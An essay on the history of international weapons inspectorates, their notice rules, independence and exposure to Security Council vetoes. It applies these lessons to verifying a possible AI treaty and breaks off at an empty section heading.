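Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every training run above a certain size. A company has declared that one of its data centres only runs finished models for customers. An engineer there tells a foreign government that half the chips are secretly training a new model. How soon inspectors could check would depend on which inspection rules the treaty's drafters had copied.

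| | UNSCOM's rights | Challenge inspection | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | The inspectors | Another member state | The agency |
| Notice | None | 12 hours before the team lands | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on site |
| Latest entry under the rules | Immediately | 27 hours after landing for a declared site, 108 for others | When the notice runs out |
| Computers and records | Inspectors examine and copy any relevant record | The host may log off and cover computers, and negotiates the rest | Inspectors see specified records, and the host may protect commercial secrets |
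| Evidence at risk before entry | Files that staff can delete while guards delay the team | The model, its logs and any portable equipment | The model and its logs, with less time to move hardware |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A company could send a copy abroad in under half an hour over a connection of ten gigabits per second. Deleting the original would take less time, and if the files were encrypted, staff could make them unreadable in seconds by destroying the key. Even two hours' notice of an inspection would give the company enough time to do both, and if inspectors had UNSCOM's rights, a short argument at the gate might too.

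The challenge inspection rules have another gap. Inspectors at the perimeter may check departing trucks, but the annex exempts people leaving on foot and their personal cars. That was a sensible concession when the contraband was drums of chemicals, but an engineer could carry this model out in a coat pocket or send it over fibre-optic cables that nobody at the exits would be watching. Managed access would be a greater problem. Under managed access, a chemical plant can cover its computers to protect information that is peripheral to the inspection, but in a data centre the computers are what the inspectors came to see.

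Other evidence would last longer. Even with a five-day delay, the company probably could not remove tens of thousands of chips unnoticed, and the electricity supplier would have its own records of the site's power use. Inspectors could compare those records with the company's declared customer traffic. Chip invoices, network operators' records and staff interviews might also help. Together, this evidence could show that the company had used far more computing than it could explain. It would be less likely to show what the model could do or whether a copy existed elsewhere.

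The IAEA can tolerate giving a day's notice because nuclear programmes move slowly and leave physical traces. It sorts a state's possible routes to a bomb by how long they would take, and its shortest category is two years or less. An AI treaty would have to create its own evidence for inspectors. Baker draws on a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which each advanced chip occasionally stores a record of the model it is working on. Inspectors could later examine a sample of chips and check whether the records matched the declared training runs. The treaty could also make companies keep their logs for several years and treat missing logs as a violation, so that companies would no longer benefit from deleting them. A company could still try to tamper with the chips, so someone would also have to inspect them for tampering.

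Stationing inspectors permanently would avoid the problem of notice. Wasil and colleagues report that under START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, each side kept inspectors at certain facilities of the other around the clock. The inspectors checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty. The 2010 New START treaty dropped the arrangement, perhaps because of its cost. Stationing a few people at each frontier data centre might be affordable, since there are far fewer of these than ordinary data centres, but a host would be admitting foreigners to its most valuable laboratories every day.

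### What METR saw at Anthropic

Some AI companies already voluntarily admit outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish their conclusions.

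METR's first large assessment under this kind of access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked at the company without payment to METR for eleven weeks from 12 August, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

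METR had eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the company's help, which is more access than most arms inspectors have had to a site. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it had reserved the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

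The arrangement eased the conflict between access and secrecy by letting METR see a great deal and redacting evidence from the published report. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. This is a real drawback because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot decide between them. The assessment also measured the pace of research at a willing company, so it is weak evidence of how a company suspected of breaking a treaty would behave.

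Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a host state can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of an inspection report, but the OPCW's staff decide whether to agree, and every member government receives the final version. If an AI treaty gave companies Anthropic's redaction rights, member governments would have to take the inspectors' word for much of what they found. Whether a rival government accepted the inspectors' word would depend heavily on who had appointed them and who could dismiss them.

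## Who controls the inspectors: UNMOVIC, 1999–2007

Governments are more likely to accept inspectors' findings if no rival government controls the inspectors. An inspectorate's independence depends largely on four things:

- **Who pays its staff.** People on a government's payroll may go on working for that government.
- **Who appoints its head.** The head chooses the sites, signs the reports and has to resist pressure from all sides.
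- **Who supplies its intelligence.** Inspectors without satellites or informants of their own tend to search where others tell them to.
- **Who judges its findings.** A report that a country has disarmed has little effect if somebody else decides whether to believe it.

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and kept paying them, and UNSCOM relied heavily on the United States for aerial photographs, listening equipment and technicians. In early 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had taken advantage of these arrangements. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which was designed largely in response to those reports.

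### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

The Washington Post and The Boston Globe described two eavesdropping operations. UNSCOM had asked for the earlier one, in which it used commercial scanners to listen to the low-powered radios that Iraq's security services used when moving weapons and documents out of the inspectors' way. On 6 January 1999 the newspapers reported that the United States had also used the recordings to study Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for the December 1998 bombing. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the American government confirmed installing the equipment, and that it had passed on what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for the overlap between intelligence on the weapons and intelligence on the regime, because the same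 units guarded both.

*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999), published in The Washington Post on 2 March, revealed the other operation. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with video cameras, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. The American technicians who built the stations worked for US intelligence, and they hid antennas inside that picked up the Iraqi army's ordinary communications. The inspectors had no use for this material, and UNSCOM's leaders apparently knew nothing of the operation. An American official explained the secrecy by saying, "We did not want to rely on a multinational body."

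Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted the story because Iraqi agents often took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. His successor, Butler, reportedly told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". American spokesmen had earlier denied placing agents on UN teams, but now declined to repeat the denial.

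The problem with the camera relays could recur with AI inspectors, who might monitor data centres through sensors or through functions built into the chips. American companies design most of the advanced chips, so China would have good reason to ask who had made the monitoring equipment and what else it could do, even if the inspectorate hired neutral staff.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan denied having any evidence for the January reports. His statement, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), also said that supervising UNSCOM was the Security Council's job. The accused government sat on the Council, so it was one of UNSCOM's supervisors. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. Iraq had shut the inspectors out before the reports appeared,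 so the affair did not end the inspections, but it made UNSCOM's return much less likely.

### The Amorim panel and the vote on Resolution 1284

On 30 January 1999 the Council asked a panel chaired by Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, how to restart inspections. Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). The panel reported to the Council that the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes was gone (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels established*). It recommended handling the remaining questions within a tougher system of long-term monitoring, and giving inspectors "a clear United Nations identity" and an independent source of funds. The panel warned that even the best system would be useless unless Iraq accepted it, and left the Council to decide how to obtain that acceptance.

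The Council took almost nine more months to agree on Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC on 17 December 1999. Eleven members voted in favour and none against, but China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, so only two of the five permanent members voted for the new inspectorate. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) records Russia's warning that its decision not to block the resolution did not oblige it to go along with enforcement. China asked why Iraq would cooperate if it could see no end to sanctions. It also accused UNSCOM of misleading the Council and wanted the Council to have "absolute control" over the new body.

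### The redesign, feature by feature

Resolution 1284 made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter. The article forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. The April 2000 organizational plan (United Nations, 2000) provided that the UN would pay nearly all UNMOVIC staff. Experts on a government's payroll could join only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval.

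UNMOVIC lost experience as a result. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, and the rest had to compete for jobs at UNMOVIC. The rule also cannot stop a government from questioning its citizens once their UN contracts end, as American officials admitted doing with the people they had lent to UNSCOM. An AI inspectorate would face a similar difficulty with companies. Article 100 also bars instructions from any other outside authority, including an AI developer, but an inspector might still hope for a well-paid job at the company under inspection.

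The Secretary-General appointed UNMOVIC's head, subject to the Council's approval. Annan proposed Ekéus, the most experienced candidate available, but Russia, China and France objected. On 27 January 2000 the Council approved Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, according to Security Council Report's *UNMOVIC* (2006). The approval requirement gave the permanent members influence over the inspectorate before it had hired anyone, and made it harder for any of them to dismiss Blix later as a rival's candidate.

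The Council created a **College of Commissioners**, which Blix chaired and whose sixteen other members could only advise him on policy and on his reports. The Amorim panel had discussed a stronger body, which would have included representatives of Council members, considered Iraqi complaints and perhaps been chaired by an elected Council member. Several commissioners were serving officials of the permanent members' governments, so those governments could raise objections early but could not give Blix orders.

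Iraqi oil again funded the inspections. The resolution made Iraq liable for all of UNMOVIC's costs, so no government could weaken the inspectors by withholding its contribution. The closest equivalent for AI might be a levy on large data centres, but the states hosting them would have to agree to collect it.

Intelligence was to flow in one direction, from governments to UNMOVIC. Only Blix and a single office would receive it. The office would assess it critically and share sensitive items only with people Blix named. Officials could still ask a government to clarify a tip, which might reveal what they were investigating. The one-way rule kept governments from using the inspectors to collect intelligence for them, but UNMOVIC depended on governments for secret information about where to look.

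Every three months, Blix had to consult the College and report to the Council. The resolution gave the inspectors' judgement unusual weight. Once Iraq had cooperated for 120 days under a working monitoring system, the Council intended to suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time. If Blix or the head of the IAEA then reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise. An adverse report could therefore restore sanctions without a vote, and any permanent member could veto an attempt to stop this. Suspending sanctions after a favourable report, or renewing the suspension, still required a Council vote that any permanent member could veto. The Arms Control Association's *Security Council Replaces UNSCOM; Paves Way for Inspections, Sanctions Relief* quotes Iraq's deputy prime minister complaining that the resolution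 fell short of "Iraq's legitimate demand to lift the embargo".

### Three years of waiting and 111 days of inspections

Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years, although the redesign addressed many of Iraq's complaints about UNSCOM. Trevor Findlay, a verification scholar, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* that the staff used the time to work through UNSCOM's files, choose priority sites and train a reserve of inspectors, including in Iraqi culture and history.

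Iraq agreed to inspections on 16 September 2002, under American military pressure. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which strengthened the inspectors' powers and gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply. Inspections began on 27 November. The inspectors' independence may have made it easier for Iraq to give in, but Iraq had rejected the same inspectorate when the Council was divided and an invasion seemed unlikely.

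By 17 March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors. The IAEA's nuclear inspectors made another 237 visits to 148 sites. Iraq did not block UNMOVIC from entering any site, as it had blocked inspectors before 1999. In February 2003, the United Nations (2003) reported that every inspection so far had been unannounced, and that inspectors had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of their visits in advance.

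Iraq was less helpful in other ways, delaying permission for surveillance flights and obstructing private interviews with its scientists. Blix judged Iraq's cooperation to be good on process but not on substance. Iraq had still not accounted for anthrax and the nerve agent VX that it had once made. The inspectors' own coverage had gaps, as they had visited only seven sites in the southern third of the country.

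The inspectors found no stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had resumed its banned programmes. They found a small number of empty chemical warheads, apparently from before 1990. They also found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the 150-kilometre limit, and had destroyed some 70 of them when they had to stop work. At his last briefing, in June 2003, Blix warned the Council against assuming that weapons existed merely because Iraq could not account for them, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003).

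The UN withdrew the inspectors on 18 March, and the American-led attack began the next day. The Council had not agreed that Iraq's failures justified a war. UNMOVIC's conduct in those months is good evidence that the redesign worked, because the inspectors reported results that undercut the American and British case while both governments were pressing for a different answer. But independence gave the inspectors no power over what governments did with their findings. An AI inspectorate could likewise report accurately that a laboratory was complying and still not prevent a rival from attacking it.

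### Four years without access to Iraq

UNMOVIC's inspectors never returned to Iraq, but the organization continued for another four years. In May 2003 the Council announced that it would revisit the mandate. UNMOVIC never saw the interviews, documents or site reports of the American-led Iraq Survey Group. UNMOVIC's staff in New York studied satellite images, which showed that looters had stripped many former weapons sites. They traced some of the missing equipment to Jordan and the Netherlands, and wrote a history of Iraq's programmes more than a thousand pages long.

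By 2006 this work cost about $1 million a month in Iraqi oil money, which Iraq's new government wanted for reconstruction. Most Council members wanted to close UNMOVIC, but its mandate had no end date, so closing it required a new decision that any permanent member could veto. Members also disagreed over whether anyone had shown that Iraq was disarmed. Russia wanted UNMOVIC and the IAEA to examine the Survey Group's evidence and report their own conclusions. The United States saw no need for a final report and refused to open its intelligence files. Security Council Report thought leaving things as they were might be "the path of least resistance", because members did not want to reopen their dispute over the war.

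On 29 June 2007 the Council adopted Resolution 1762, which immediately ended UNMOVIC's mandate. Fourteen members voted in favour and Russia abstained. The resolution relied on a letter in which the American and British foreign ministers gave assurances that "all appropriate steps" had been taken to eliminate Iraq's known weapons. Iraq had also asked for the closure. UNMOVIC never certified that Iraq had disarmed, and Russia gave this as its reason for abstaining. South Africa voted for the resolution but argued that the decision should have rested on a UN assessment, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007).

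UNMOVIC's acting chairman, Demetrius Perricos, told the Council that day that his staff still could not account for 25 of the banned missiles, 326 missile engines and more than 7,900 pieces of dual-use equipment, among other items (United Nations, *5710th meeting*, 2007). He acknowledged that some "residue of uncertainty" was unavoidable and left the Council to decide whether it was acceptable. More sampling, interviews and access to the Survey Group's papers could have settled some of these questions. The Survey Group's main conclusion, that Iraq had no stockpiles, matched UNMOVIC's, so Iraq probably had no hidden arsenal even though its disarmament was never certified.

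The Security Council relied on assurances from two governments that had invaded Iraq when it closed UNMOVIC, an independent inspectorate. A resolution founding an AI inspectorate could make this less likely by requiring the inspectors to submit a final assessment before any vote to close it. The Council could later override that requirement, but its members would have to do so openly.

### Proposals for a permanent inspectorate

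Several people who knew the Iraq inspections well wanted the Council to keep the organization it had built. Ekéus proposed in the SIPRI essay that a permanent Council body concentrate on weapons and their production and leave the routine monitoring of nuclear material to the IAEA. The new body would investigate suspected chemical and biological weapons, follow trade patterns and warn the Council of possible threats. Analysts would work at headquarters, and trained inspectors elsewhere would be ready to travel at short notice.

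Blix left UNMOVIC in June 2003 and chaired the Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, an independent international body with Swedish funding. Its report, *Weapons of Terror* (2006), recommended a small technical unit under the Council that could organize inspections when needed. Findlay, who wrote a study for the commission, favoured a larger body that would absorb all of UNMOVIC's capabilities. The Council or the Secretary-General could send this body to investigate, and a state could invite it in to demonstrate compliance. Its briefings would be especially useful to the Council's elected members, who often lack experts of their own.

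One argument for a permanent commission was that no international organization inspected biological weapons or missiles under existing treaties. A permanent commission would also save time. Rosenberg (2004), in *Enforcing WMD Treaties*, reported that UNMOVIC could send about 25 inspectors within 24 hours and call up some 370 trained experts within one to two weeks. By comparison, nearly four months had passed between UNMOVIC's creation and the Council's approval of its organizational plan. Rosenberg estimated that a permanent commission would need only 30 to 35 inspectors and technical experts, plus fewer than 20 support staff.

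The argument for a permanent staff is even stronger for AI, because inspectors' technical knowledge would go out of date quickly and evidence could disappear before a new team assembled. Rosenberg suggested that the Secretary-General could send inspectors without a Council vote when a state asked for them. But even with a permanent staff, the Council would have to order the inspection of a state that refused, and a permanent member could veto the order.

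France and Sweden led the private campaign for a permanent body, and the United Kingdom later joined them. The United States declined to discuss the idea until its own search of Iraq was over, and then favoured closing UNMOVIC. The European Union had discussed a permanent UN inspection capability, but some of the other permanent members resisted the proposal, and by mid-2006 the Council was no longer considering it. Members may also have worried about UNMOVIC's archives, which contained details of the companies and countries that had supplied Iraq's weapons programmes.

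The permanent members probably had less to gain from a standing inspectorate than the other members did. They had their own intelligence services, and an inspectorate might contradict them, as UNMOVIC had contradicted the United States and the United Kingdom in 2003. In Resolution 1762 the Council praised UNMOVIC's expertise and encouraged governments to maintain similar skills. UNMOVIC had trained 380 experts for its reserve list, and its last training course, in Qatar, had ended a week before the vote.

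## Where the veto can stop an oversight body

A permanent member can veto the creation of an inspectorate. If it lets that vote pass, it usually gets further chances to obstruct the inspectors. Oversight bodies depend on collective decisions at up to four stages: creation, any expansion of their powers, renewal of their mandates, and termination. Treaty agencies face similar decisions, but their own members chose the voting rules.

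### The four stages

The Security Council can create an oversight body only if nine members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it. States can found a treaty agency without a hostile great power, which can refuse to join but cannot block the others. Drafters sometimes lose this advantage by requiring particular states to ratify. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China are among those that have not, so the treaty is still not in force after thirty years.

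New powers for a Council-created body require another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. Members of a treaty agency can add a power by ordinary vote if it fits within the existing treaty. If they have to amend the treaty, a single state may be able to block the change. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment fails if any member votes against it at the amendment conference. The IAEA avoided amending existing agreements by making the Additional Protocol a separate agreement.

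A mandate needs renewal only if it has an end date. The Council often sets one, perhaps because reluctant members will accept a temporary body more readily than a permanent one. If a body has no end date, a veto can stop the Council from closing it. Treaty agencies rarely need renewal, though their members must regularly agree on a budget.

| Stage | Council-created body | Treaty agency |
|---|---|---|
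| Founding | Any permanent member can prevent it | No single state can prevent it, unless the treaty names states that must ratify first |
| Widening of powers | Any permanent member can prevent it | A majority can often decide under the existing treaty, but one state may be able to block an amendment |
| Renewal | Any permanent member can end a body by vetoing an extension | Seldom necessary, apart from the budget |
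| Termination | Any permanent member can keep an open-ended body alive | The members decide together, and one state alone can only leave |

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria

The civil war in Syria allows an unusually close comparison between the two kinds of body. The OPCW's fact-finding mission there could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to name those responsible. Russia and the United States both supported it, as the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* notes, and the vote was unanimous. The Council extended the Mechanism for another year in 2016.

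The Mechanism attributed six attacks in three reports. It held Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, and Islamic State for the attacks at Marea in 2015 and Um-Housh in 2016.

The report on Khan Shaykhun was due by 26 October 2017, about three weeks before the mandate expired. Russia wanted to discuss the report before voting on an extension, according to the Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks*. The United States pressed for a vote on 24 October. UN News (2017) reported that Russia's motion to adjourn the meeting failed by four votes to eight. Russia then vetoed the extension, which eleven members supported.

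The Council tried again after the report came out, but on 16 November Russia vetoed a revised American draft, which again had eleven votes in favour. A Russian draft, which Bolivia put to the vote, won only four. The next day Japan proposed an extension of just 30 days. Twelve members voted for it, Bolivia and Russia voted against, and China abstained. This was Russia's third veto, so the Mechanism ended at midnight.

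Russia said it objected to the Mechanism's methods. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*, the Russian draft criticized the lack of visits to attack sites and of a full chain of custody, a record of everyone who had handled the evidence. It would have sent investigators to Khan Shaykhun and the Syrian airbase at Shayrat. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, compared the case with the misleading American claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. The British ambassador replied that Russia would not accept any investigation that blamed its Syrian ally.

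Some of Russia's criticisms had merit. Egypt also wanted visits to the sites, and Ethiopia had doubts about the report's conclusions, though it voted for the American draft. But Japan's draft asked the Secretary-General to propose changes to the Mechanism's structure and methods within 20 days, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) records. Egypt voted for Japan's draft. Russia said it had already ruled out a brief technical extension and that any renewal had to correct the fundamental flaws first. A government that mainly wanted better investigations would probably have accepted Japan's 30-day extension.

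### The OPCW takes over the task

On 29 May 2018, the United Kingdom and eleven other countries asked for a special session of the OPCW's member states. More than 64 governments approved the request (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). The session took place in The Hague on 26 and 27 June. According to SIPRI, members rejected five amendments to the British draft and then adopted it by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions.

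The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, or 71 of 106, and it received 82. Opponents would have needed 42 votes to block that many, but they had 24. Russia's vote had the same weight as that of Malta, one of the draft's sponsors.

*Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, the text the OPCW adopted in 2018, required the organization's staff to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. This covered cases in which the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not reported. Any member investigating an attack on its own territory could also ask the OPCW for help identifying the attackers. The staff would share information with a body that the UN General Assembly had created to collect evidence of crimes in Syria.

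Russia argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the OPCW to establish facts but left assigning blame to the Security Council. On this view, giving the OPCW the power to assign blame required an amendment, which Russia could have blocked with its single vote.

The decision sets out its supporters' legal case. It relies on Article VIII of the convention, under which the conference of member states may decide any matter within the convention's scope and must review compliance. It also cites a paragraph of the verification annex on investigations of alleged use. Under that paragraph, inspectors are to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons, and the decision defines the new task in similar words.

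The supporters probably had the better argument, since members can hardly review compliance without knowing who used the weapons. But the convention never expressly authorizes the OPCW to name perpetrators. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would notice that a two-thirds majority interpreted the convention as granting that power 21 years after it took effect. Some might insist on narrower wording, which would make the AI agency harder to adapt as the technology changed.

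In its first report, issued in April 2020, the OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council then condemned this by a vote rather than by consensus, as HSToday reported. The team later held Syrian government forces responsible for attacks at Saraqib and Douma, and Islamic State for another at Marea. Russia rejected the team's legitimacy throughout but had no veto to stop its work.

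### What differed between the two cases

Both cases involved the same country, task and main opponent, and they occurred within eight months of each other. But the Mechanism ended when its mandate came up for renewal, whereas the OPCW only had to widen its powers. The Mechanism's expiry date contributed as much to its end as the Council's voting rule did. If the Council had set no end date, Russia would have needed a new resolution to close the Mechanism, and France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have vetoed it.

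The nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018 and the attack on Douma in April also helped the OPCW's supporters. By June, more governments may have been willing to vote for an investigation than the previous November, partly because the Council had failed to extend the first one.

The OPCW also already existed, with laboratories, trained staff and a mission working on Syria, which was a member. AI has no such agency, so supporters of one would have to negotiate a treaty and persuade states to join before they could strengthen it by majority vote.

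Neither case offers much evidence about access. The Mechanism did not visit Khan Shaykhun. Syria under Bashar al-Assad refused to cooperate with the OPCW's team, which worked largely from samples, interviews, images and documents gathered elsewhere. Neither body could impose sanctions. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions that other Council members proposed in response to the Mechanism's findings, and the veto remained an obstacle after the OPCW's later findings.

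### The North Korea experts and their replacement

Russia was protecting an ally when it used its veto over Syria. Its veto over North Korea ended the work of a panel of experts that had also been investigating Russia. The Council created the panel in 2009, through Resolution 1874, to help its sanctions committee analyse evidence of violations. The Secretary-General appointed the eight members, and the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year.

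On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate for the UN panel of experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained. AP (2024) reported that the sanctions remained in force, but the panel closed at the end of April. Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, had said before the vote that the panel added no value, according to China Daily (2024). The *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024), from France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea and by Russia itself. The five countries' explanation is more convincing because Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

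Russia had voted for the panel in 2009 and for strict sanctions in the following years. A permanent member's vote to create an oversight body is therefore poor evidence that it will vote to renew that body. Governments' interests change, sometimes because of what an oversight body finds. An American or Chinese government might support an AI inspectorate while its companies had little to hide, then want to end it after the first embarrassing report.

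In October 2024 the United States and ten other governments announced a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The others were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The team's first report, in May 2025, described North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, including ammunition shipments and the deployment of troops. The second, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Koreans who work abroad as computer programmers under false identities. It estimated that North Korea had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024.

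These reports are detailed, and no permanent member can veto the team. But all eleven governments are on the same side of the dispute, whereas the panel's eight experts included a Russian and a Chinese national. The Council had also urged every UN member to cooperate with the panel, and the team has no such backing. Russia and China can dismiss the team's findings as Western accusations more easily than they could dismiss a UN report.

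A similar coalition could monitor AI development in a hostile country through satellite images, chip sales and its members' intelligence services, but it would have no right to enter a data centre there.

### The reverse veto

One permanent member can close a body that has an end date by vetoing its renewal, even when all the other members want to keep it. If there is no end date, the Council has to adopt a resolution to stop the measure, so one permanent member can keep it going against the wishes of the other fourteen. David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this the reverse veto in 1993.

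Caron was writing mainly about sanctions, which the Council imposes when most of its members agree that a threat exists. Even if nearly all of them later change their minds, a single permanent member can block a change of policy. Caron thought this weakened the Council's legitimacy, because states find it harder to accept measures that continue without general support. The problem extends to inspectorates, as shown by UNMOVIC, which survived for four years after its inspectors left Iraq.

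The North Korean sanctions show that the veto's effect depends on whether a body's mandate expires. The panel of experts had a one-year mandate, so Russia could end it by vetoing its renewal. The sanctions and the committee that oversees them have no end date, so Russia cannot end either without the consent of France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

A long fixed term for an AI inspectorate, such as the ten years the Council gave the 1540 Committee in 2022, would make both problems less frequent. Caron suggested writing a different voting rule for termination into the original resolution. For example, the resolution could close the inspectorate once any nine Council members notify the Secretary-General that they consider its work finished. The permanent members would have to accept this rule only once, when they voted for the resolution, and could not veto the closure afterwards.

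### How snapback reversed the veto on Iran

The best-known attempt to draft around the veto is the "snapback" rule in Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015. The resolution endorsed a deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and the Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. The rule worked in three steps:

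1. A state that took part in the deal notified the Council that, in its view, another was seriously failing to carry out its commitments.
2. The Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopted no such resolution, the old sanctions returned automatically.

The vote was on continuing the sanctions relief, so a veto would have restored the sanctions instead of blocking them. A permanent member that participated in the deal could therefore start the process and then use its veto to guarantee that the sanctions returned.

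The rule left room for argument over who counted as a participant. The United States tried to invoke it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that the United States had lost the right to invoke the rule, and the attempt had no practical effect at the UN.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft would therefore have failed even without the veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend Resolution 2231 by six months failed by the same margin. Sanctions from six earlier resolutions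 returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records Russia's statement that "there has been no snapback". Russia first argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had not followed its procedure for settling disputes, UN News (2025) reported. Russia later added that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025. It said the old sanctions had lost their force in 2015 and nothing had revived them, according to UN Transcripts. The United Kingdom replied that the snapback rule required only a participant's notification. The British reading fits the rule's wording and purpose better, since a condition that Russia could dispute indefinitely would have given Russia back its veto.

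Winning the legal argument did not restore the monitoring. Snapback revived the Council's Iran sanctions committee and the authority for a panel of experts, but the panel's members still had to be appointed. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported that Guterres proposed experts but the Council never approved them. The committee also lacked a chair. Russia and China blocked the Council's whole programme of work for March 2026 because of the dispute.

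In August 2026 the ten elected members and the five countries due to join the Council in January jointly protested the missing chairs. An analyst told Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for the return of the sanctions.

The experts' mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension that eleven Council members supported, so the revived panel ended without ever having any members. France had argued that snapback legally restored the panel and that the Council needed to renew it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by 1 October the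 United States was promoting a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. France had mentioned the North Korea team as a possible model.

Snapback also reduced the IAEA's access. Iran had agreed with the agency on 9 September 2025 to resume cooperation, but moved to suspend that agreement in response to the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

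An AI resolution could use the same technique. For example, a ban on selling advanced chips to a country could take effect 30 days after the chief inspector reported a refusal of access, unless the Council voted to prevent it. The Iranian case suggests that the drafters should protect the inspectors' posts as well as the penalties. They could let the Secretary-General appoint staff without the Council's approval, and avoid giving any essential task to a committee that works by consensus. All five permanent members would still have to let the resolution pass. Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 because it was part of a deal they wanted.

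### Obstruction without a Council veto

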